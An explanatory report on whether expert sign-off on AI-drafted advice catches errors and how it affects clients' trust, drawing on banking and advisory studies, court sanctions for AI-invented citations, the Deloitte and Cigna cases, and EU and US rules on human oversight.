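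Rare but dangerous mistakes are harder to detect. If the AI makes one in every 1,000 renewals, there is a 29% chance that none of the first 1,250 cases will contain one. Once sampling begins, if 10% of cases are audited, the first such mistake to be audited will, on average, be the tenth to occur. If the auditor notices only a third of the mistakes in audited cases, the first one noticed will, on average, be about the thirtieth.

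Utah has other safeguards besides the audit. In the care pathway pilots, a company has to report a severe problem within 24 hours, and the service then returns to physician review of every case. Patients can also ask for a person at any time, and when an AI sends a renewal directly, the pharmacist can refer it to a physician. So a licensed person still handles the prescription before the patient takes the medicine. If the travel firm gave up sign-off, the family would be the first people to read a proposal.

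### The case against stepping back

Physicians' organisations object to the last two phases. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every case. It has since set up a working group with the board.

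The American College of Physicians (ACP) adds that a refill request may be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. This is a good argument for credence services in general, although an AI that asks good questions might also discover the decline, and some busy physicians renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. In travel planning, last year's itinerary may no longer suit a grandmother whose walking has got worse, even if her family's request to repeat the holiday looks easy to automate.

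Another risk is that the AI changes after it has passed its tests. TechTarget cites a warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, that companies may significantly alter a system once it is in use, with less scrutiny than it received at the start. Tuning Doctronic's AI to approve more renewals would be such a change. Nobody would have tested it on the cases it newly approved, and the results from the cautious version would be little guide to how well it handled them.

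The companies' monthly reports are a useful model for any firm that wants to reduce review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, any complaints or harm it learns of, and a random selection of cases. A travel firm could keep the same records and note which version of the AI was used for each one. At 40 family trips a month, it would need more than six months to reach 250 trips, and the AI model that writes its drafts might well change before then.

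## How clients respond to advice a human has reviewed

An expert who reviews an AI's draft can improve the proposal and make the client more willing to trust it and act on it. Either benefit can occur without the other. A travel designer may reassure a family by putting her name to an itinerary she hasn't changed. She can also help them without their ever learning that she exists, for example by replacing a Florence hotel that has six steps at its door. Few studies measure the two effects separately, though a firm needs to do so to know what it gains from paying a reviewer.

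### Bankers with the final say

The most useful study, *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025; published in *Management Science*), took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks. It first measured how bankers changed an AI's investment advice, and then how the bank's customers responded to the advice.

The investments were personal loans from an online lending platform. An investor earned interest if the borrower repaid and lost the whole investment if the borrower defaulted. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, including the borrower's income, job and reason for borrowing. It correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of the loans held back for testing.

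In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. They earned €10 for a correct recommendation on one loan drawn at random from each round. The researchers hid the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying a yes or no. The bankers' recommendations on whether to invest matched the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw the rating and 70% after. Their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

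Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. This also didn't improve the advice. For the second stage, they chose ten loans and used the bankers' most common recommendation on each, which differed from the AI's on two. The bankers turned down a care worker's loan that the AI had rightly recommended, and accepted an engineer's loan that the AI had wrongly rejected. As a result, both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans.

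### What the customers did

That autumn, research assistants approached customers in two of the bank's branches, and 130 gave usable answers. For each loan, customers decided whether to invest €100 or keep the money, once before receiving advice and once after. The researchers promised to pay at least one customer in ten according to one of that customer's decisions, so each choice could affect what a customer was paid.

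The researchers randomly assigned 45 customers to advice from the AI. Another 42 received the bankers' version and were told that a banker had worked with an AI and had the final say. The remaining 43 received the same version but were told only about the banker.

The AI and the bankers gave the same recommendation and risk rating on four loans. For those loans, customers followed the recommendation in 68.3% of decisions when it came from the AI alone and in 79.2% when a banker had worked with the AI. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, including the differing advice on the other six loans, the estimated gap was 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6.5 to 24.5).

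The gap was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on a human when they feel uncertain. That is plausible, but with so few customers, the difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance.

Telling customers about the AI's part in the bankers' advice seems to have had little effect on whether they followed it. Customers who knew about the AI followed the advice 5.4 points less often than those who heard only about the banker. This difference was not statistically significant, though the true drop could be as large as about 13 points.

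Yang and colleagues also report that customers who knew a banker was involved earned payoffs 44.9% higher than those advised by the AI alone. The figure comes from a logarithmic scale on which a total loss counts very heavily. Eight fewer total losses in every 100 decisions would produce roughly the same figure but add an average of only about €8 per €100 staked. Both groups received the same recommendation on eight of the ten loans, and six of those eight recommendations were correct, so following them more often would usually help.

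Across all three groups, the average payoff from customers' decisions fell from about €115 before they saw any advice to €111 afterwards. One likely reason is that, although the advice was right seven times in ten, both the AI and the bankers warned against the most profitable of the ten loans, which would have more than doubled the investor's money.

It is uncertain how far this applies to travel, because a family can picture Siena much more easily than it can judge a stranger's credit. The L.E.K. survey suggests that many travel clients want a person involved but doesn't show whether they would follow that person's advice.

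### Why the banker's name mattered

The description that customers read of the banker and the AI stated that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them. The description of the AI alone had no similar reassurance, so some of the effect may have come from the reassurance rather than the presence of a human.

To deal with this, Yang and colleagues repeated the test online in 2024 with German speakers, 87 of whom gave usable answers. Everyone received the bankers' version of the advice on the same ten loans, with similar descriptions of the adviser and the same statement that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed the advice in 71% of decisions when they believed a banker was involved and 65% when they believed it came from an AI. The adjusted gap was 7.1 percentage points, less than half the estimate from the bank, but both samples were so small that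 the true effects could be the same.

Before learning who would advise them, participants estimated how accurate each kind of adviser would be. On average, they expected the AI to be right about 70% of the time and a banker to be right less often. They therefore seem to have followed the banker for some reason other than expected accuracy.

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect instead to emotional trust, or how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement was associated with more emotional trust, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. The researchers estimate that, through emotional trust, a banker's involvement raised the rate at which these participants followed the advice by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.6). They found no such effect among confident participants.

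This explanation has weaker support than the main result. Participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so some may have reported trusting an adviser because they had already followed the advice. Answers to the questions about the adviser's competence were also not very consistent with each other, so the experiment could have missed an effect of beliefs about quality. But the main result is that people followed the same advice more often when they knew a human had been involved, and a firm can act on that without knowing why.

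### A human who explains the algorithm's portfolio

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, studied clients who dealt with a human adviser for months or years, unlike the bank's customers, who never spoke to the banker who advised them. Their data cover about 55,000 investors in a large American service between 2014 and 2018. An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies it as Personal Advisor Services, a division of the investment company Vanguard, where Greig works.

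An algorithm asked for each client's age, income, investment horizon and preferences, then produced a financial plan and a portfolio. The client booked a call with a human adviser, who explained the plan, completed the sign-up and gave support afterwards, including help with tax and debt. The algorithm managed the investments throughout. This arrangement differs from sign-off, where the expert can change the draft, but it is a good way to isolate what a human adds by explaining and reassuring.

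Every client in the study had an adviser, so Greig and colleagues could not compare human advice with none and instead compared advisers with one another. The service gave each new client an adviser who was free at the right time and had room for more clients, without considering how good the adviser was. This quasi-random assignment should distribute clients much as a random draw would. Clients of different advisers were similar at the start, apart from small differences such as an average age of 64.5 in one group and 65.6 in the other.

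The researchers rated each adviser by the share of clients who stayed with the service. When studying a client, they left that client out of the adviser's rating, because a client who quit would otherwise lower the rating used to predict quitting. They then split the advisers into high-retention and low-retention halves.

| Share of clients who quit in a month | When the client's average return was positive | When it was negative |
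|---|---|---|
| High-retention advisers | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Low-retention advisers | 0.44% | 0.62% |

Clients of high-retention advisers quit less often in good times, and their quit rate rose less after poor returns. After three years, 90.6% were still with the service, compared with 86.8% of the other advisers' clients. When the researchers looked only at the previous month's return, a loss made no difference to the quit rate among clients of high-retention advisers, while the rate among the others rose from 0.45% to 0.58%.

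Better investments cannot explain this, because clients' returns depended largely on the market and on how much they held in shares. Beyond those two factors, who their adviser was explained almost nothing more. The advisers therefore affected whether clients kept to the plan but not what was in it.

Meeting records suggest that high-retention advisers kept more clients by arranging extra meetings, mostly outside the compulsory check-ins. Their clients spent 133 minutes a year in meetings, compared with 115 minutes for other advisers' clients. When markets fell, low-retention advisers spent more time with clients than usual, but by then it was apparently too late to keep some of them. Low-retention advisers' clients also spent about 16% more time on the service's website. Clients who left these advisers were more likely to say that they disagreed with the service's investment philosophy or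 wanted to manage their own money, whereas those who left high-retention advisers were more likely to mention cost or performance.

Advisers were not randomly assigned to hold more meetings, so the meetings may not be what kept clients. Advisers who call more often may also explain things better or be more likeable. The idea is still worth testing in travel, since the extra meetings would take only eighteen minutes a year if they do help. A designer could call the family a week before departure to go over the plan, and the firm could see whether they cope better with a cancelled train than families who first hear from their designer on the day.

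### What the estimate of 9.6% means

Greig and colleagues also tried to estimate the value of a better adviser. In their model, a client regularly decides whether to stay or quit, based on what she believes the algorithm will earn for her and on a steady benefit or discomfort she gets from being in the service, whatever it earns. An adviser can influence both. The researchers then fitted the model to the actual pattern of quitting.

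In the fitted model, a high-retention adviser makes a new client as confident about the service's returns as about 20 years of results would, compared with about 12 years for a low-retention adviser. The high-retention adviser also provides a steady benefit worth an extra return of 0.3% a year, roughly what the service charges. Altogether, a client with a low-retention adviser would need a one-off payment of 9.6% of her initial wealth to be as well off as with a high-retention one. For the median client, who had about $479,000 in the service, that is about $46,000.

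The 9.6% is the value of a better adviser compared with a worse one, so it doesn't measure what a human adviser is worth compared with none. It is a model estimate based on decisions to stay, not an amount anyone paid. Most of it comes from the steady benefit, and an extra 0.3% a year takes about 30 years to add up to 9.6%, a long time for clients whose average age was 64.

Greig and colleagues acknowledge that the model also cannot distinguish an adviser who informs clients from one who merely persuades them, because both would produce the same behaviour. It is unclear whether a good adviser matters more to new clients or to experienced ones when returns disappoint, because different passages of the 2025 draft support opposite answers.

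Staying was probably good for most clients. People in the service earned higher average returns after fees than comparable customers who managed their own money, though they had chosen to join, so the service may not explain the whole difference. Greig and colleagues estimate that the lower quit rate is worth about 0.26% of a client's assets to the firm, which would gain that amount even if the client would have done better elsewhere.

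### When clients learn that AI wrote the draft

At the German bank, adding a human to AI advice made customers more likely to follow it. Many travel and law firms face the opposite situation, in which clients assume a person does the work and then find out about the AI.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output did not prevent a drop. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves.

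This finding and the bank study's can both be true because the two start from different expectations. A customer who expects a machine learns that a human is also involved, while a client who expects a designer's own work learns that a machine did some of it. The studies also measured different things. Schilke and Reimann measured how much people trusted a person who admitted using AI, whereas Yang and colleagues recorded whether customers followed the advice. A family might trust their designer a little less and still book the trip she recommends.

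A travel firm that begins with a chatbot has an advantage here, since the family already knows AI is involved. They may still assume the designer planned the itinerary herself. Telling them at the start that the software drafts the itinerary and she checks it will probably lower their trust somewhat, but much less than letting them find out from a strange sentence in the proposal.

Telling people that a human was involved does not always make them trust AI-assisted advice more. Glessmer (2025) quotes a medical study by Shekar and colleagues in which people trusted answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. Describing the writer as a doctor assisted by AI did not significantly improve their ratings. The bank's description may have worked better because it was more specific, telling customers that the banker always made the final decision, but the studies differ in many other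 ways.

### The label and the writing

Clients also react to how advice sounds. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested writing style separately from the source label. For each of eight money problems, they wrote the same facts, numbers and recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum. Their 285 American participants saw the versions with the correct label, the wrong label or no label.

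Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and how well the advice fitted the person's situation. They still preferred it on eight when there were no labels, and correct labels added little. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which used a very similar design, also found that style had the strongest influence on how people judged the message and its safety, while an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable.

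Clients may value an expert's advice partly for the way she writes, which a firm could teach its AI to imitate. Clients would then find good drafts easier to accept, but bad drafts would sound just as trustworthy.

Kapadia and colleagues found that labels had a clearer effect when they were false. Participants rated the AI-style text about half a standard deviation higher for quality and fit when it was presented as a planner's work than when it had no label. They also noticed more differences between the writing styles when they believed an AI, rather than an expert, had written the advice. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes people read more critically, while an expert label encourages them to defer.

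If that is right, clients check a plan less carefully when an expert has signed off on it. A mother who thinks software planned the trip may check the restaurants for nuts, but she may skip this if she sees that a designer approved the plan. The evidence is still thin. The researchers treat the comparison as exploratory, and because all the versions gave the same recommendation, the experiment did not test whether an expert's name leads people to miss a serious mistake.

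### Letting the client see a correction

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) gives firms that use AI as a second reader a reason to hesitate before showing clients the errors it catches as proof of careful work. In the study, 157 participants played students planning a timetable with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that the student was not allowed to take a course. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book or asking an AI, or an AI monitoring the conversation pointed it out. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

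Participants who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, even though the mistake had done no harm. They did not trust the AI more for catching it. The effect on the adviser seemed smallest when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but the differences between the three methods could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues used an artificial setting with low stakes and an AI that was always right. Even so, a designer whose AI finds a mistake in her itinerary would do well to correct it before the family sees it. The study did not test the reverse, in which the client learns what the human corrected in the AI's draft. The family might be grateful that the designer noticed the steps in Florence, or might wonder what else the software got wrong.

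### When trust grows faster than quality

The bank study allows a rough estimate of the effect of sign-off once clients react to it. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. The designer corrects 35% of the faulty drafts, about the same share as physicians did in the experiment with planted errors, and spoils 2% of the sound ones. The estimate assumes that clients accept 68.3% of proposals from an AI and 79.2% of those with a designer's name on them, as the bank's customers did on the four loans with identical advice. It also assumes that clients accept faulty proposals as readily as sound ones.

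| How the firm sends its proposals | Clients who act on a sound proposal | Clients who act on a faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| From the AI alone | 615 | 68 |
| Designer reviews and signs each one | 726 | 66 |
| Designer signs each one without reading it | 713 | 79 |

The designer's review lowers the number of faulty proposals from 100 to 83, but clients accept more proposals because they trust her, so the number who act on a faulty one barely changes. Most of the benefit comes from the 111 extra clients who accept a sound proposal. At these acceptance rates, a review has to achieve a net reduction in faults of about 14% to keep the number of clients who act on faulty advice from rising. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were faulty to begin with, the review would raise the number of clients who act on faulty advice from about 14 to 26.

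In the last two rows, the careful designer and the one who reads nothing both produce 792 bookings, so managers cannot tell them apart by sales. A firm that judges its reviewers by sales or client satisfaction gives them no reason to check anything. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that a human's involvement can lead customers to rely on poor advice, and they recommend continuously monitoring the quality of the advice.

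The assumption that a designer's name raises acceptance of faulty proposals as much as sound ones needs testing. The advice was all correct on the four loans where the bank's customers received identical advice, so the acceptance rates in this example cover only good advice. Both groups also received the same wrong recommendation on two other loans, but the 15.5-point estimate averages those two loans with the rest. The online result is also an average over ten recommendations, three of them wrong, so it doesn't show whether a banker's involvement made people follow the wrong ones more often. In travel, a family would notice some faults whoever had signed the proposal, such as a flight on the wrong day, but would be much less likely to notice that a kitchen is careless with nuts.

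Removing the human also has a drawback, because customers who heard only from the AI ignored correct advice in almost a third of decisions on those four loans. In medicine or pensions, rejecting a sound recommendation may harm a client more than accepting a slightly faulty one. Where an AI's drafts are already good and clients are reluctant to use them, an expert may help most by explaining the proposal without changing it, as the advisers in the American service did. She then makes no harmful edits, but she also lends her credibility to any faults in the draft, so someone else has to look for them.

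A firm could also specify what the designer checked, since "Reviewed by our expert" may lead the family to assume that she checked everything. The firm could instead write that she confirmed step-free access with each hotel on Monday and has not yet heard from two restaurants about nuts. It could then ask the parents to check the list of allergies, since they know the allergies better than she does. Kapadia and colleagues similarly recommend showing clients the assumptions and calculations behind the advice, though they did not test whether this helps people notice faults.

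## Failures that reached clients, and the rules on who answers for them

When a reviewer misses a fault and someone outside the firm finds it, the case sometimes appears in a court ruling, an official letter or the news. These documents can show step by step how a review went wrong, which most experiments cannot. They don't show how often review fails, because firms rarely publish the faults their reviewers catch, and faults that nobody notices go unrecorded. Faults that are easy to prove are also overrepresented. An outsider can establish in minutes that a book does not exist, but newspapers won't report that a family was booked into a slightly worse hotel than the best one available.

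### The hot springs at Weldborough

An AI-written article on the Tasmania Tours website recommended Weldborough Hot Springs as a tranquil spot in the forests of north-east Tasmania. The springs do not exist, as Ralphs (2026) reported for CNN. The company's owner had outsourced its marketing to another firm. According to The New Daily (2026), he normally reviewed each post, but this one went online while he was abroad.

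He could stop a post if he happened to be there, but publication did not wait for his approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, he was a switch when he should have been a gate. A travel firm can easily make the same mistake with its proposals, and may not notice until its designer goes on holiday and proposals go out unreviewed.

He might have missed the error anyway. Euronews (2026) reports that the article listed the invented springs alongside the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs in the south of the island, so someone who knew that Tasmania had thermal springs might have seen nothing odd without looking for the invented ones on a map.

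### A brief that only its author had to check

The Law Offices of Michael S. Lamonsoff, a New York law firm, required lawyers who used AI to personally review and confirm the results. One of its lawyers broke this policy in an appeal for a woman who had tripped on a pavement. Loudon (2026), in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, reports that the lawyer's brief cited cases that did not exist, misdescribed real ones, and invented quotations from the state's highest court that contradicted the actual law. The lawyer told the court that he had negligently failed to verify the AI-assisted part of his research, and he could not remember which tool he had used.

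He could have found the faults by looking up the cases in a legal database. But the policy relied on the person who had asked the AI for help to check its answer, and he was presumably pleased with it. The court fined him $8,000 and the firm $2,500.

The opposing lawyers did not report the faults either, so the judges had to raise them. According to Marshall Dennehey, a law firm that wrote about the ruling, the court criticised the lawyers for filing their own briefs without mentioning the invented material.

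Larger firms with more elaborate policies have had similar failures. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge for a filing that contained material invented by AI. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the firm's admission that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that its separate review of citations had missed the errors. Opposing lawyers found them. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of about 440 lawyers that required meticulous review of anything an AI produced. The lawyer who drafted its faulty filing had published an article about the dangers of using AI without verification.

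### Five signatures and no check

The most detailed account of a failed review is in a 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the District of Kansas, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* Five lawyers put their names on two briefs in a patent dispute, and the court required each to explain, under penalty of perjury, what he had done before doing so.

| Lawyer | What he did before the briefs went to court | Fine |
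|---|---|---|
| Main author, over 30 years' experience | Asked ChatGPT twice for supporting cases and did not check them | $5,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical changes | None |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read them | $3,000 |
| Senior counsel | Did not read them, and was on holiday abroad when they were filed | $3,000 |
| Local counsel | Read them in full on the day they were due, but looked up none of the cases | $1,000 |

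The last fine follows from the combined total of $12,000 given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1576* (2026).

Nobody checked the citations. The main author says he had intended to, and may have believed he already had. The others relied on him or left the briefs to those working on them. If five people had each checked independently, with a 35% chance of catching a given fault, the fault would have got past all five only about 12% of the time.

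Local counsel came closest to a real review. He said none of the citations had drawn his attention. In an earlier filing he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original case and corrected it. Reading this way works for a tired colleague's mistakes, because they are visible on the page. The citations ChatGPT invented had names, dates and page numbers, so he would have had to open the cases to find anything wrong.

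The citations were also suspiciously helpful. The author had asked ChatGPT to write an order as if it were the judge, rejecting the other side's motion with supporting case law, and it produced remarkably strong authority. A travel designer might be relieved when the AI finds a step-free hotel beside the cathedral at half the usual price, but such a convenient result is a good reason to phone the hotel to check.

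The lead lawyer's firm had banned all use of AI, and its lawyers argued that, because of the ban, they had no reason to suspect AI had been used. But the main author worked for a different firm, which the ban did not cover. The court ordered the lead lawyer to introduce procedures for verifying citations, since a ban without training, enforcement or checking would not prevent a repeat. The Tasmanian company also got its faulty text from outside the company. A travel firm that buys parts of its itineraries from local agents should assume that some of them use AI, whatever its own policy.

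### References that an AI completed at the end

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Seven weeks after the date on the final report, a journalist told the department that an academic had found numerous errors in it. The department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) include the journalist's list of errors. Deloitte had attributed two books to a legal scholar who had written neither, and cited an article that also seemed not to exist. Fortune (2025) reports that the review also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

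The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later disclosed that it had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, which it called "publishing-related" tasks. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for failing to follow appropriate review and oversight processes. Neither the apology nor the released letters identify who should have checked the references, or what that person saw.

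The AI may have completed the references after the experts had finished reviewing the argument. Completing a citation means stating a fact, so somebody has to check it even when it is treated as formatting. Sign-off therefore has to come after the last step in which an AI can change the text. Likewise, if software rewrites the itinerary for the family's trip into friendlier prose, the designer has to approve it after the rewrite.

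Checking that each source existed would not have been enough. One reference, cited to support principles for modular system design, gave the wrong title for a real article. According to the journalist, that article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Even if that is true, a client who cannot judge the analysis has to rely partly on visible signs of care, including the references.

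### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, approved each decision. But ProPublica, in an investigation with The Capitol Forum, reported that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one.

Cigna's PxDx system is older and much simpler than a language model. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each diagnosis, and an algorithm flags claims that don't match. According to former employees, doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to reject 50. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way. One doctor rejected 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed of 1.2 seconds per claim.

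Spending two minutes on each of those 300,000 claims would have taken 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 30 doctors, which Cigna had no plan to pay for. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, called manual review of every rejection an administrative hassle. The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. Training them to resist automation bias would have made little difference, because the system was designed for fast review.

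One rejected claim was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. A firm with so few appeals would learn very little about its residual error rate by counting complaints.

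Cigna called ProPublica's description incorrect. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It later said the report was full of factual errors (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*). The review times come from internal company documents, but they do not show how many rejections were wrong, and a simple matching rule may be right most of the time.

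### Why the faults got through

| Case | Main cause | What made it worse | Who found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian hot springs | Review skipped | Publication did not wait for the reviewer | People outside the company |
| New York brief | Review skipped | The author was his own reviewer | The judges |
| Kansas briefs | Nobody clearly responsible | The one signer who read them closely opened none of the cases | Opposing lawyers |
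| Deloitte's report | Review skipped, by its own account | Possibly, the AI changed the text after the expert review | An outside academic |
| Cigna's denials | Review too fast | Reviewers did not open the patients' files | A patient and an independent doctor |

In most of these five cases nobody did the check, though five hand-picked cases cannot establish which cause is the most common. In the experiments with planted errors, participants had every draft in front of them, so the catch rates measured there are probably too high for a working firm. If a designer catches 35% of faults in the drafts she reads, but one draft in five goes out unread, the firm's overall catch rate is 28%. Better screens and second AI readers may raise the catch rate for drafts that someone reads, but they do little for the drafts nobody reads.

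A missing reviewer is also much easier to detect than an inattentive one. Software can refuse to send a proposal until a named person has opened it, and can record whether that person also opened the client's conversation. This would have stopped the Tasmanian article, but not local counsel in Kansas, who read every page.

### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that an AI invented. The total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He includes cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). He does not try to count every false citation. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list, which had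 reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

In most of the American cases the party was representing itself, so these were not failures of professional review. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October and found that 885 involved self-represented parties and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings and orders to explain.

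Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, analyzed 114 lawyers' cases and found that solo lawyers and small firms accounted for the overwhelming majority. Solo lawyers have no colleague to check their work, so this may be evidence that a second reader helps. But small firms may file more of the kinds of case that end up in the database, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes.

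Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers are receiving fewer faulty drafts, but they may be catching the same share of faults as before. For a professional firm, the decline may also be smaller than it appears from these counts, because an invented case is the easiest legal fault to prove. A real case cited for something the judges never decided is harder to spot, and the New York and Kansas briefs contained several such citations.

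Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Nobody can calculate an error rate from his count without knowing how many filings were AI-assisted. Court filings also get unusually thorough scrutiny because the other side pays its lawyers to find mistakes, while a family's travel itinerary has no opposing party to check it.

### Asking practitioners

Surveys capture failures that never become public, but the available ones come mostly from companies with something to sell. In September 2026, Macabacus, which sells software for creating and checking financial models and documents, announced a report based on a survey of its users and conversations with clients and prospects. Its press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), argues that most firms lack the checks needed to catch such errors.

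Even if the 62% is accurate, the error rate could be very low. Suppose each person had seen 1,000 documents go to clients, and each document had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an AI error that the person later heard about. About 63% of them would know of at least one error. With 100 documents each and an error rate of 1%, the share would be about the same. Macabacus could ask its 75,000 users, but that isn't the number who replied.

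A survey by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, produced a much lower figure: 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or people outside the company, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards* gives the sample as 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals and 367 investors. The question covered only errors found by audits, which would exclude any that a client noticed first. Tech.co's *A Quarter of IT Leaders Say AI Mistakes Have Impacted Their Business* reports another survey, in which around a quarter of IT leaders said that AI mistakes had affected customers, clients and profits.

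The surveys suggest that errors reach clients in many firms. A firm would learn more by having an expert audit 200 of its own proposals, chosen at random.

### What the rules require of a reviewer

American lawyers have some of the clearest duties. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The Kansas court held that a signer cannot delegate this duty, so relying on an experienced colleague was no defence. The lawyers broke the rule, which does not forbid AI, by failing to check whether the cases existed and supported their argument.

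The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. It sets no fixed amount of checking, because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. It also requires managers to set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues are trained and meet their professional obligations. The opinion is guidance, but courts have begun to punish poor supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a federal judge fined a Californian lawyer mainly for failing to oversee a colleague, and describes this as rare.

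Some courts now also require a written AI certification in filings, including a Florida court that has done so since January 2026 (White & Case, 2026). After its own failure, one American firm began requiring each lawyer to check the citations or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The second option avoids duplicated work, but it could recreate the chain of assumptions seen in Kansas unless the other lawyer records what she checked.

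Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

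A firm cannot escape Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who rejected claims in batches without opening the files would probably fail that test, although the GDPR did not govern Cigna's American claims. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Britain wrote the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into law in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

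Article 22 matters to a recruiter who rejects applicants or a bank that refuses loans. It will rarely apply to a holiday proposal, because the family can turn it down.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

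These duties cover only high-risk systems. The Act's list includes AI for selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, while AI in many medical devices qualifies by a separate route. The list does not include travel planning or ordinary drafting in a private law firm. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A recruiter or clinic should confirm which date is in force before making plans.

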